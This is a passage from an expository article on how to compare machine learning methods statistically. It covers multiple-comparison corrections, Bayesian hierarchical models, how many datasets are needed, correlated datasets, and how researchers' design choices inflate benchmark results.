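where q depends on the number of methods and the significance level. Here the critical difference is 2.569 × 0.488 = 1.25. The best and worst versions are only 1.18 apart, so no pair differs significantly.

A researcher who had planned only to compare the default version with the three tuned ones would reach a different conclusion from the same data. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from those three comparisons, tests the smallest against 0.05/3, the next against 0.05/2 and the last against 0.05, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The p-values are 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607, so two of the tuned versions are significantly better than the default. This plan involves three comparisons, whereas the Nemenyi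 test makes six. Because the conclusion can depend on the plan, the researcher must choose it before seeing the results.

García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, show that researchers who want to compare every pair of methods can use more powerful tests than Nemenyi's. If A and B perform equally, and B and C do too, then so do A and C, which means that some combinations of true and false hypotheses are impossible. Five methods make ten pairs. Once a test has shown that one pair differs, at most four methods can all be equal, and they form six pairs, so at most six of the other nine equalities can hold. Shaffer's procedure therefore tests the second-smallest p-value against 0.05/6, while Holm's uses 0.05/9. On five classifiers and 30 datasets, Nemenyi's test found four significant differences, Holm's five, Shaffer's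 six and the more complex Bergmann–Hommel procedure eight. All four procedures limit the chance of any false positive to 5%.

### How other entrants change the verdict

A more serious weakness of average ranks is that the order of two methods can depend on which other methods are in the study. Suppose A beats B on eight of ten datasets. If they are the only two methods, A's average rank is 1.2 and B's is 1.8. If the study also includes four methods that score below both on the eight datasets where A won, and between B and A on the other two, A's average rank becomes (8 × 1 + 2 × 6)/10 = 2.0, while B's is still 1.8. B is now ahead, although neither method's scores have changed.

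Benavoli, Corani and Mangili made this objection in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015), and recommended tests that use only the scores of the two methods being compared, such as Wilcoxon's. Researchers who classify time series, such as heart recordings, have largely followed this advice. *The Heterogeneous Ensembles of Standard Classification Algorithms (HESCA)* (2017) replaced the Nemenyi test with pairwise Wilcoxon tests and Holm's correction, and *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes the field's main collection of datasets, recommends the same. Both still use Demšar's Friedman ranks. Researchers usually show the results in a critical difference diagram, which places the methods along a line by average rank and joins those that do not differ significantly.

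The diagram therefore still depends on which other classifiers are included. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz et al., 2023) compared five time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. Replacing one of them, ResNet, with STSF moved DrCIF from below InceptionTime to above it in the ranking and made the difference between the two statistically significant. The significance can change because Holm's thresholds depend on all the p-values in the study, even though the Wilcoxon p-value for two classifiers depends only on their own results.

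They propose replacing the diagram with a table that gives, for every pair of methods, the average difference in score, the wins, draws and losses, and the Wilcoxon p-value. *Bake off redux* (2023), a large comparison of time-series classifiers, used both formats for eight methods on 112 datasets, and the two gave conflicting results. One method, WEASEL 2.0, won more often than it lost against both RDST and QUANT, but its average rank was worse than theirs.

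The table also has drawbacks. Eight methods make 28 pairs, and if all eight were equally good, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would still find one or two significant differences on average. Pairwise results may also fail to produce a ranking, because A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Voting systems have the same problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no reasonable rule for combining voters' rankings can always produce an overall ranking in which the order of two candidates doesn't depend on how voters rank the others. A team that only wants to know whether A beats B doesn't need a ranking and should use the pairwise result.

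Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction were still a standard method in 2026. *MARS* (Magnitude-Aware Rank Statistics, 2026) describes them as more powerful than the Nemenyi test but objects that ranks hide whether a win was narrow or large. This is true of Friedman ranks, which treat a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 10. The Wilcoxon test gives larger leads more weight, but the weight depends only on how the leads rank by size.

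### What a significant difference leaves out

Other critics object to significance testing itself. In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* (2006), Drummond argues that two different algorithms almost never perform exactly equally, so a researcher with enough data can always reject the hypothesis that they do. Rejecting it doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter, and the difference may come from unequal tuning. Testing a poor comparison makes it look more rigorous than it is, and Drummond thinks that reviewers who insist on tests accept marginal improvements and reject papers with new but unproven ideas.

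Drummond recommends confidence intervals instead, which answer part of the objection. In the ten-dataset example, the 95% interval for A's mean lead runs from 0.09 to 0.97 points, so the lead is probably real and probably smaller than one point. An interval can't make up for a poor comparison either. Drummond concedes that tests may still help guard against reading too much into large effects in small samples, which are common with ten datasets or fewer.

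A non-significant result is also easy to misread, because it may only mean that there were too few data. Benavoli and colleagues quote a paper that called the lack of a significant difference "quite a remarkable conclusion". They argue that the field should replace significance tests with Bayesian analysis. This starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before the experiment, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The posterior gives the probability that A is better than B, whereas a p-value gives the probability of data at least this extreme if the two were equal.

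### A Bayesian model of the next dataset

Demšar knew of no test that could use both the differences between datasets and the correlated results within each one. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, with Demšar among them, built a model that does. It has two levels:

x_i ~ Normal(δ_i, Σ_i)

δ_i ~ Student(δ_0, σ_0, ν)

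Here x_i is the list of A's leads in all the cross-validation runs on dataset i, and δ_i is A's true lead on that dataset. The matrix Σ_i contains the dataset's noise level and the Nadeau–Bengio correlation between runs, so a noisy dataset gets less weight. The true leads come from a population that follows a Student distribution with mean δ_0 and spread σ_0. This distribution resembles a bell curve but, when ν is small, allows a few datasets to lie far from the rest.

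The model estimates all the true leads together and pulls each one towards the average. In a simplified version, the estimate for dataset i is

w × (measured lead on i) + (1 − w) × (average lead), with w = σ_0² / (σ_0² + noise variance)

If true variation and noise are equally large, w is 1/2. In the ten-dataset example, the lead of 1.5 points would shrink to about 1.0, and the loss of 0.6 to almost zero. Shrinking the results usually improves the estimates, because the most extreme ones are probably partly due to luck. In a simulation with ten datasets, it reduced the average squared error by about 60%.

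Corani and colleagues also define a zone of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, which they set at one percentage point either way. The model then gives the probability that A's true lead on a new dataset will fall above, inside or below the zone. For the ten-dataset example, a rough calculation that treats the leads as exact draws from a bell curve gives a 73% chance that the next lead will be within one point of zero, 24% that A will lead by more, and 2% that B will. The t-test and Wilcoxon test found a significant difference, but the two methods will most likely be practically equivalent on the next dataset.

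Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers on 54 datasets in this way. The five were naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier; AODE and hidden naive Bayes, which are refinements of it; J48, a version of C4.5; and grafted J48, a variant of J48. The table shows four of the ten pairs.

| Pair | Wilcoxon p | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, AODE | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
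| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 0.65 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| AODE, J48 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| J48, grafted J48 | below 0.001 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The Wilcoxon test and the hierarchical model give opposite results for J48 and its grafted variant. The grafted version does better on most datasets, but by tiny margins. The Wilcoxon result is significant because the differences so consistently have the same sign. The hierarchical model classifies the two as equivalent because nearly all the differences are inside the equivalence zone, and halving the zone doesn't change this.

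Each of these probabilities is a share of draws. The model draws thousands of plausible values for the population's parameters and records, for each draw, which of the three outcomes is most likely on the next dataset. An "equivalent" score of 1.00 means that equivalence was the most likely outcome in every draw, not that equivalence is certain. A draw that gives equivalence a probability of 0.67 counts as much as one that gives it 0.90.

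In simulations where the true average difference between two methods was half a point, the Wilcoxon test on 50 datasets rejected equality about 25% of the time. The hierarchical model never found a difference and declared the methods equivalent in about 40% of cases, but it was more likely than the Wilcoxon test to miss true differences just above one point. In a more realistic simulation, one classifier was better by more than a point in 65% of the settings. With 36 datasets, the Wilcoxon test and the hierarchical model each detected its advantage only about 28% of the time.

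Most of the change in verdicts comes from the zone, not from Bayesian statistics. Benavoli and colleagues note that, for a single dataset, their Bayesian test with a standard prior uses the same distribution as the corrected t-test. Significance tests can also establish equivalence. Corani and colleagues say they can't, but that is true only of tests whose null hypothesis is a difference of zero. Medical researchers have long used equivalence tests, whose null hypothesis is that the difference is large. On the ten leads, such a test rejects a mean lead of one point or more (p = 0.02).

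The zone therefore needs a better justification than being the default. Under the one-point rule, the team's 0.8-point lead would count as equivalence. That may be reasonable at 90% accuracy, but at 98% a one-point gain would halve the number of errors.

### Adding tuning, seeds and the properties of the data

The hierarchical model takes each method's tuning as given. Mixed-effects models, which combine fixed and random factors, can include it. *DECoVaC* (2019) proposed a model of this kind with terms for the network, optimizer, hyperparameters, seed and rerun. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, developed the approach further, using language tasks. They fit two models to all the scores:

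Without a difference between methods: Y = β + b_s + ε

With a difference: Y = β + β_c I + b_s + ε

Y is the score of one trained model on one test text s, and b_s is how much easier or harder that text is than average. I is 1 for the new method and 0 for the baseline, so β_c is the new method's lead over the baseline. A likelihood ratio test then checks whether including β_c improves the fit to the scores by more than chance would explain. The researcher can also add a property of the text, such as its readability, and let the lead depend on it.

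Hagmann and colleagues use the example of R3F, a method for training programs to summarise news articles, which was reported to have achieved a record score. They first compared the best R3F model with the best baseline model. On a measure of word overlap with human summaries, R3F scored 44.72 and the baseline 44.15. The difference was highly significant but small, at a tenth of a standard deviation, and on a related measure the gains came mostly from easy texts with common words. They then included all 30 combinations of the settings in the original paper with five seeds. R3F's average fell to 41.06, and the baseline was clearly ahead.

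To find the cause, Hagmann and colleagues split the variance of R3F's scores into components. Differences between articles accounted for 56% of the variance, the hyperparameter λ for 15%, and the seed for less than 1%. They treat the articles' share as a reliability coefficient because it shows how far the scores reflect the texts rather than the training conditions. By a common rule of thumb, 56% is moderate reliability.

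The reversal does not show that R3F is worse. R3F's average includes a poor value of λ that anyone tuning λ would reject, while the baseline has no such hyperparameter and varied only by seed. The comparison estimates how R3F performs at a setting picked at random from its inventors' list, and few users would choose a setting that way. The comparison is still relevant because the inventors said they aimed to make training less sensitive to settings.

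The p-values need more caution because the two models have a term for each article but none for each training run. A bad value of λ lowers the scores on thousands of articles at once, yet the models treat those scores as separate pieces of evidence about the method. Clark found the same mistake in psychology, with words in place of training runs. Adding a term for each run to the models would fix it.

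All the test articles also come from one dataset, so a claim about other datasets would need more datasets and a term for the differences between them, like Yarkoni's u_j. Hagmann and colleagues tested R3F on a second dataset, of Reddit posts, where its inventors had reported a gain of six points on the same measure. The original split into training and test data was not available, so they used a different one, and the gain was no longer significant.

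The team has three datasets, with a lead of 0.8 points on each. The Wilcoxon and sign tests both give p = 0.25, the lowest value possible with three datasets. The t-test gives p = 0 because it estimates uncertainty from the spread of the leads, and three identical leads have no spread. A hierarchical model would avoid both extremes, but with so few datasets its estimate of the spread would depend heavily on the prior.

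## How many datasets are needed, and which ones?

With three datasets, the team cannot get a significant result from a Wilcoxon test, no matter how many runs it adds. The number of datasets it needs depends on how much A's lead varies between datasets, how much it varies between runs on one dataset, and how small a lead the team wants to detect.

### More runs or more datasets

Suppose that A's true lead varies between datasets with a standard deviation of σ_B, and that noise makes each run on a dataset vary with a standard deviation of σ_W. If the team tests J independent datasets with K runs on each, the variance of the average lead is

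σ_B²/J + σ_W²/(JK)

More runs reduce only the second term. The table shows the effect when σ_B is 0.6 percentage points and σ_W is 1.0.

| Datasets | Runs on each | Total runs | Standard error of the average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 0.19 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 0.15 |

Using ten times as much computing on the same three datasets barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 60 runs over 20 datasets halves it. This is true even though the noise within a dataset is larger than the variation between datasets.

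The formula is also generous to extra runs, because it treats their noise as independent, although runs on one dataset usually share test examples.

Adding a dataset usually takes more work than adding a run, since someone has to find the dataset, clean it and tune both methods on it. If adding a dataset takes as much work as c runs, the most precise design for a fixed total amount of work has K = √c × σ_W/σ_B runs per dataset. When c is 9, that is five runs. Work equivalent to 280 runs then allows 20 datasets with five runs each, which gives a standard error of 0.17. The same work would allow 28 datasets with one run each (standard error 0.22) or five datasets with 47 runs each (0.28).

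### Calculating the number of datasets

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of datasets is roughly

J ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)²

Δ is the average lead that the researcher wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the measured leads across datasets, including noise. In the earlier example with ten datasets, σ was 0.62 points. Detecting the observed average lead of 0.53 points takes about 11 datasets. Detecting 0.25 points takes about 48, because halving the lead quadruples the number of datasets needed. The formula assumes that σ is known. A t-test uses an estimate of σ instead, which raises the numbers to 13 and 51.

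Smaller studies miss most differences of this size and overestimate those they detect. If the true lead is 0.25 points, a t-test on ten datasets detects it only about 20% of the time. The observed lead must be at least about 0.44 points to be significant, nearly twice the true value. With three datasets and the same σ, the test needs a true lead of about two points to reach 80% power.

Boulesteix and colleagues included a similar calculation, for a one-sided t-test, in their 2013 framework. They took realistic values of σ from three published comparisons of classifiers for gene-expression data, which used 6, 7 and 11 datasets. By their formula, detecting a difference of five percentage points in error rate requires four datasets if σ is 3 points and about 26 if it is 10. They concluded that comparisons in this field with the usual five to ten datasets are "substantially underpowered".

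No single number of datasets is enough for every comparison, because σ, the standard deviation of the differences across datasets, depends heavily on which methods are compared. In a study of 50 datasets, a classifier using all the genes had an error rate 3.8 points higher than a version using 500 genes (σ = 6 points, p = 0.00005) and 3.6 points higher than a version using ten (σ = 10 points, p = 0.009). The average differences were nearly equal, but the second p-value was much larger because the differences varied more between datasets.

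Boulesteix and colleagues suggest estimating σ from a pilot study on a few datasets, but a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If the ten leads in the example were drawn from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for σ would run from 0.43 to 1.13 points, and detecting a lead of 0.25 points could take from about 23 to 160 datasets. The researcher should also set Δ to the smallest lead that would matter in practice, rather than to the lead observed in the pilot, which may be large by chance.

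### How many datasets researchers use

Only 6% of empirical results at NeurIPS 2019 and 8% at ICLR 2020, two leading machine learning conferences, used more than ten datasets, according to a survey cited in *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022). Bouthillier and Varoquaux sent the survey to authors from both conferences. Varoquaux's summary, *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, reports that 35.6% of the NeurIPS authors and 48.6% of the ICLR authors replied. The dataset figures therefore rely on what a minority of authors said about their own work.

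*Towards Quantifying the Effect of Datasets for Benchmarking* (Kohli, Feurer and colleagues, 2024) examined 27 recent publications on tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). These publications used an average of 11.7 datasets in their main experiments, and 70% used ten or fewer. In a survey of 215 papers from 2008 to 2010, the average was 8 and about 81% used ten or fewer, so the increase has been modest.

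Kohli and colleagues also ran 11 algorithms on 187 datasets from these publications, then ranked the algorithms on subsets of those datasets. The rankings varied a lot when the subsets were small, whether the datasets were chosen at random or by popularity, so two papers that each use a few datasets could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same algorithms.

The increase was much larger in research on unbalanced data, where one class is far rarer than the others. A popular remedy is SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class at random points between existing ones. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, 2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies of SMOTE and related methods. The median number of datasets per study rose from 6.5 before 2010 to 23 since 2021. They attribute this partly to KEEL, a software project that released dozens of ready-made unbalanced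 datasets.

The computing time required makes such numbers harder to reach in other fields. Perez-Lebel and colleagues compared 12 ways of handling missing values on 13 prediction tasks, which took about 520,000 processor hours, or 60 years on a single processor. They had only four tasks with 100,000 training examples, and they acknowledge that the benchmark had little power at that size.

### Datasets that share a source

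The SMOTE studies provide less evidence than their numbers suggest, because many of the datasets come from the same sources. Intharah and colleagues listed every dataset in 73 papers and found 775 distinct names, after allowing for differences in spelling and punctuation. When they grouped versions of the same dataset together, there were 491 source families. Versions of the Yeast dataset, for example, appeared in 39 of the 73 papers. Yeast has several classes, and researchers turn it into many two-class problems by choosing which classes to treat as rare and which as common. Two of these problems contain exactly the same 51 rare examples and differ only in the common ones.

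Versions of one source differ, so counting them as a single dataset may discard information. In 14 versions of Yeast, the ratio of common to rare examples ranged from 2.5 to 41.4. To find out how closely results on such versions are related, Intharah and colleagues used 11 papers that compared a new method with SMOTE on several versions of the same source. Within each paper, they ranked the new method's margins over SMOTE on a scale from 0 to 1.

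Two versions of the same source were 0.29 apart on average, compared with 0.34 when the source labels were shuffled. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large (p = 0.002), although the test was described as exploratory. The source was not related to whether the new method won or lost.

If the margins were normally distributed, this gap would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.25. In general, k versions with correlation ρ provide as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent datasets, so 14 versions with a correlation of 0.25 are equivalent to about 3.3. A researcher who counts them as 14 will therefore report a standard error that is far too small.

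This can change the conclusion of the ten-dataset example, where the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.027. Suppose the first four datasets, on which A led by 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 1.5 points, turn out to be versions of one source. Averaging them gives a single lead of 1.075 points and leaves seven leads in total. A's losses, of 0.1 and 0.6 points, still have ranks 1 and 5, and 14 sign patterns still give a rank sum of 6 or less. But seven leads have only 128 possible sign patterns, compared with 1,024 for ten, so the two-sided p-value rises to 28/128, or 0.22. A's average lead also falls from 0.53 to 0.30 points, because three of its four largest wins were on this source.

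Averaging the versions from each source makes the estimand an average over sources rather than datasets. It can also be too strict because it counts the versions as one dataset, while four versions with a correlation of 0.25 carry about as much information as 2.3 independent datasets. A mixed-effects model with a term for the source can use this extra information, but it needs several sources with more than one version each to estimate the correlation.

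Finding the shared sources takes care because dataset names are unreliable. At least two papers reported a size for each of 192 datasets, and the sizes differed for 90 of them. Thyroid had 7,200 examples in five papers and 720 in four. One paper's 20 datasets included a full set of satellite images and, under a different name, its training portion.

Datasets can also be related without sharing a name. The 13 tasks that Perez-Lebel and colleagues used came from only four health databases, two of which supplied five tasks each. Tasks from one database often involve the same patients and ways of recording data. If a method benefits from how the hospitals behind one database record missing values, it may perform best on all the tasks from that database for the same reason.

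Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, argues that adding tasks does not make a ranking more stable if the tasks are alike. Oh compared leading language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A lead counted as fragile if it met any of three conditions:

- The leading model won on 60% of subjects or fewer.
- Its average lead was no more than 0.2 standard deviations of the leads across subjects.
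- Removing a fifth of the subjects or fewer could reverse the order.

The share of fragile leads was about the same with seven subjects as with all 57. This is only weak evidence that the subjects are redundant, because independent subjects could give the same result. A model that wins on 55% of subjects in the long run will win on about 55% of them whether there are seven or 57. More subjects would still give a more precise estimate of its small advantage.

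### Would a second study agree?

Power is about whether one study detects a difference. Matteucci and Neumann instead define a study's external validity as the probability that two independent studies of the same size would produce similar results. Each study draws n datasets at random from the same population and ranks the methods on each. The external validity is then

P(MMD(study 1, study 2) ≤ ε)

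where ε is the tolerance and MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much the two sets of rankings differ. It depends on a kernel, which is a function that assigns a similarity to any two rankings, with 1 for rankings that are the same in the respects that matter:

MMD² = average similarity within study 1 + average similarity within study 2 − 2 × average similarity between the studies

If the two studies contain the same mix of rankings, these terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

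The choice of kernel depends on the research question. Suppose the ranking is A, B, C on one dataset and A, C, B on another. A kernel that compares only the winners, or only A's position, gives these rankings a similarity of 1. A third kernel counts the pairs of methods that the two rankings put in opposite order. One of the three pairs differs here, so with Matteucci and Neumann's settings the similarity is e^(−1/3), or about 0.72. An experiment can therefore include enough datasets to identify the best method but too few to establish the full order.

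For two methods, A and B, and the kernel that compares winners, the MMD is √2 times the difference between A's shares of wins in the two studies. Matteucci and Neumann derive the tolerance from a chosen limit on the average dissimilarity between results. If that limit is 5%, two studies agree when A's shares of wins are no more than 22 percentage points apart. If A wins on 80% of all datasets in the population, two studies with ten datasets each will agree about 84% of the time, and two with 20 datasets each about 93%.

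They also estimate how many datasets a study needs. The typical MMD between studies of n datasets shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the tolerance quadruples the required number. A researcher can run a pilot, resample its results to see how the MMD shrinks as n grows, and extrapolate to the chosen tolerance. If the estimate exceeds the number of datasets tested so far, the researcher adds more and estimates again.

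Matteucci and Neumann simulated this procedure with results from an earlier comparison of 32 encoders, ways of turning categories such as colours into numbers for a model. They added datasets ten at a time and required a 95% probability of agreement on the full ranking. The procedure stopped at 20 datasets, when the estimated number needed was 13. With 30 and 40 datasets the estimate was 12, so stopping at 20 would not have been a mistake.

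The number of datasets needed depended on the research question and the experimental setting. To identify the best encoder, the median of 48 combinations of model, tuning and metric needed about 15 datasets under a looser tolerance. A second case study used 45 language models on a large collaborative benchmark, with the subtasks of each task as the random factor. For some tasks, external validity was close to 1 at any study size. This can happen when nearly all the models fail nearly all the subtasks. The rankings are then all ties, so two studies agree perfectly but give almost no evidence about which model is better.

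Agreement between two studies can also be misleading if both tune A more than B, because A's lead may come entirely from tuning. The method holds factors like tuning fixed, so it cannot detect this problem.

It also assumes that researchers sample the conditions independently. Fourteen versions of Yeast are not independent, and treating them as 14 separate draws will usually underestimate the number of datasets needed. The estimates apply to the pool of datasets in the pilot, and Matteucci and Neumann state that they extend to new datasets only if that pool is representative. They tested the accuracy of their size estimates on only one artificial distribution of rankings.

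### Random, stratified and deliberately varied selection

Random selection from a list justifies the calculations above, but a small draw can miss an important kind of dataset. If a tenth of the datasets on a long list are very large, a random draw of ten has about a 35% chance of containing none of them.

**Stratified selection** prevents this by dividing the list into groups, called strata, and drawing datasets at random from each. Suppose half the datasets on a list are small and half are large, and A leads by an average of 1.0 points on the small ones and zero on the large ones. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.33 points, the overall standard deviation is 0.6, as in the first table. The difference between the groups accounts for 0.25 of the total variance of 0.36. Drawing ten datasets from each group keeps that difference from adding to the error. Ignoring noise within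 datasets, these 20 datasets are as informative as about 65 drawn at random from the whole list.

The gain depends on choosing strata that are related to the lead. In a study of unbalanced data, Intharah and colleagues found no relation between the ratio of common to rare examples and a new method's chance of beating SMOTE. The chance did rise with the share of rare examples that were borderline or outliers, judging by their nearest neighbours. Strata based on that share would probably be more useful than strata based on the ratio, although this analysis was also exploratory.

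Intharah and colleagues chose 42 of 238 tasks as a reference collection to cover the range of difficulty they had measured. They used a fixed rule based on bands of the ratio of common to rare examples and three warning signs of difficulty, including having fewer than ten rare examples per input variable. A plain average over such a collection can be misleading if difficult tasks are overrepresented relative to the population. To estimate the population average, the researcher has to weight each stratum by its share of the population.

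**Deliberately varied selection** means choosing datasets that differ in as many relevant ways as possible. Perez-Lebel and colleagues chose their four databases to vary in location, size, purpose and period. They cover French trauma centres, British volunteers, intensive care patients in Boston and a household survey in the United States. If a method performs best in all four, its advantage is less likely to depend on one country's hospitals, and a loss in one of them would suggest where that advantage ends. But because the databases were not drawn at random, the average over the four does not estimate the average over all health databases, and there is no sampling error to calculate.

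Many researchers instead use a collection that others have curated. *TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark for small and medium-sized tabular datasets whose examples are independent and identically distributed. It selected 51 tasks from 1,053 datasets and compared 16 models in about 25 million runs. If leads varied as much as in the ten-dataset example and the tasks were independent, 51 tasks would be just enough to detect an average lead of 0.25 points.

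Curation can remove datasets that do not belong in the population. The 187 datasets that Kohli and colleagues collected included photographs converted into tables, datasets whose origin they could not trace, and some that other researchers had withdrawn or advised against using. Half of the datasets were more than 20 years old. When they ranked the algorithms on datasets of similar age, the winner changed several times, so the age of a collection can affect which method looks best.

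A curated collection is not a random sample. *TabArena* describes its results as the most representative assessment of tabular methods so far, but "representative" here depends on the curators' selection criteria and judgement. Boulesteix and colleagues advise that researchers who choose only datasets that suit a method's assumptions should limit their claims to data of that kind. Researchers also have to choose the datasets before they see the results, because dropping unfavourable ones afterwards biases the average.

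For the microscope repository, the team could list the eligible datasets and group those that share photographs or patients. Because it believes that A's advantage comes from handling uneven staining, it could then sort the groups into strata by how uneven their staining is and draw the same proportion at random from each stratum. Ten datasets would give a first estimate of how much A's lead varies. If the repository has only 40 independent sources, the team may need fewer datasets than the formula suggests. For a simple random draw of J datasets from a list of N, the between-dataset part of the variance is multiplied by 1 − J/N, so testing 20 of the 40 halves it and testing all 40 removes it.

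## How far do the researchers' own choices decide the result?

The team in the running example chose the three datasets, and also chose to measure accuracy and to average the scores. Another team could reasonably have chosen differently. Such choices can change which method wins, and researchers who hope for a particular winner may favour it without noticing.

### One study, 288 rankings

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured the effect of such choices by reanalysing a finished study. That study, from 2020, aimed to compare 13 existing methods for predicting cancer patients' survival as neutrally as possible. It used 18 datasets that combined clinical records with several kinds of molecular measurement. Nießl and colleagues varied four of its choices:

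| Choice | Original study | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | All 18 | Eight subsets of 8 to 10 datasets, such as those with the most or the fewest patients |
| Metric | Integrated Brier score, which measures how accurate the predicted survival probabilities are | C-index, which measures only how well a model orders patients by risk |
| Failed runs | Fill in the method's average if under 20% of its runs failed, otherwise the score of a random guess | Three other ways of filling in the score |
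| Combining datasets | Mean score | Median score, mean rank, or number of datasets on which a method is best |

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations, each with its own ranking. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, four others reached second, and even the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which ignores all differences between patients, reached third. Ten methods came last or tied for last at least once, and the worst ranks of the other three were between 10 and 11.5.

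Few honest researchers would try all 288 combinations of choices, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a researcher who favours one method, changes one choice at a time and keeps whatever improves that method's rank. This brought eight of the 13 methods to their best possible rank and three more to within one place of it. Eleven of the 13 needed at most two changes.

These extremes make the original study look more arbitrary than it was. A model that used only clinical data came first or second in about half of the rankings, while some other methods did well only under very specific combinations of choices. Many of the differences in score were also small, which can't be seen from ranks alone. Nießl and colleagues caution that the result is an illustration and may not apply to other benchmarks.

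The metric and the datasets mattered most. Once both were fixed, how failures were treated and how scores were combined usually had much less effect. The winner can change between two metrics without any bias, because the metrics correspond to different estimands. For example, a doctor needs accurate probabilities to tell patients their chances, but may only need the right order to decide whom to treat first. Part of the effect of the datasets is probably noise, since each subset contained only about half of the datasets. When Nießl and colleagues drew subsets at random, the rankings varied more as the subsets got smaller.

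### The choice of tasks

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, found similar reversals on popular benchmarks. They ranked 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. Six different models came first on at least one set, and there were almost 60 different orders of the top three. But the other 49 models never did, so the choice of tasks decided which of a few strong candidates came first.

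On Long Range Arena, a benchmark of five tasks for models that process long inputs, four different models came first on individual tasks, but the model with the best average score came first on none. On a benchmark of 19 image tasks, the ranking of 32 models on a single task had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.6 with their overall ranking. Ignoring ties, this means that the two rankings put about 80% of pairs of models in the same order on average.

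If everyone in a field uses the same benchmark, its designers choose the tasks, and a research team can't pick ones that suit its own method. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, on which nearly all developers of general language models reported results. Seven of its eight tasks involve comparing two pieces of text, which favours networks that can process both together. In fields without a standard benchmark, such as recommender systems, researchers can choose tasks to fit their models.

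### How much picking the best analysis inflates a result

Suppose that A and B are equally good, and that any one analysis estimates A's lead with a standard error σ of 0.5 percentage points. The team tries k analyses, with different metrics or subsets of the data, and reports the one with the largest lead for A. If the estimates follow a bell curve and every two analyses have correlation ρ, the average reported lead is

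σ × √(1 − ρ) × m_k

Here m_k is the average of the largest of k independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. Correlation between the analyses reduces the inflation because a shared error raises or lowers all their results together, so the team gains nothing from that error by choosing among them.

| Analyses tried | Average reported lead, independent analyses | Average reported lead, correlation 0.5 |
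|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The chance that at least one of ten analyses shows a significant lead for A is about 14% when the correlation between them is 0.5, compared with 2.5% for a single analysis fixed in advance.

Publication can select results a second time. Suppose many teams each invent a method exactly as good as B and run one honest analysis, but journals accept only significant wins. A lead must then exceed 0.98 points to be published, and the published leads average about 1.2 points although every true lead is zero.

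### Why a new method does well in its own paper

Researchers who invented the method being tested have more opportunity than most to make choices that favour it, and more reason to do so. They know which of its settings to adjust and how to recognise when it has gone wrong, but they may run rival methods with default settings. They often tune the new method more, which can be enough to put it ahead, as the example with 40 and five trials showed. They also develop it by trying variants and keeping those that work, sometimes on the same datasets that later appear in the paper.

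In the thesis *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*, Sauer (2025), who earlier published as Nießl, argues that much of this happens unconsciously. A page limit, for instance, is a legitimate reason to leave out some results, and it is easy to leave out the unfavourable ones. Sauer also quotes the developers of MBCdeg, a method for analysing gene activity, who wrote in a preprint that "a new method needs to have some merits in order to be accepted" by journals. The sentence is missing from the final version.

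The published record fits this account. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) includes a survey in which papers often reported that their new method was better than existing ones and never that it was worse. Real progress could produce the same pattern, because inventors may abandon methods that don't work. A better test is whether the advantage persists when other people run the comparison. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) compares methods' results in the papers that introduced them with their results in later studies by other people, and Sauer reports that most methods did worse in the later studies.

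In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022), Sauer and others studied why new methods tend to look better in the papers that introduce them. They took two methods for finding cancer subtypes and two for detecting differences in gene activity, and tested each with the data, competing methods and metrics from the paper on the other method of the same type. Three of the four did worse than in their own papers. The original papers' design choices could have favoured the new methods, but the drop could also be due to the testers' inexperience with the methods, or to data of a kind that a method was not meant for. Four methods are too few to show a systematic pattern.

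### Exploratory results presented as confirmatory

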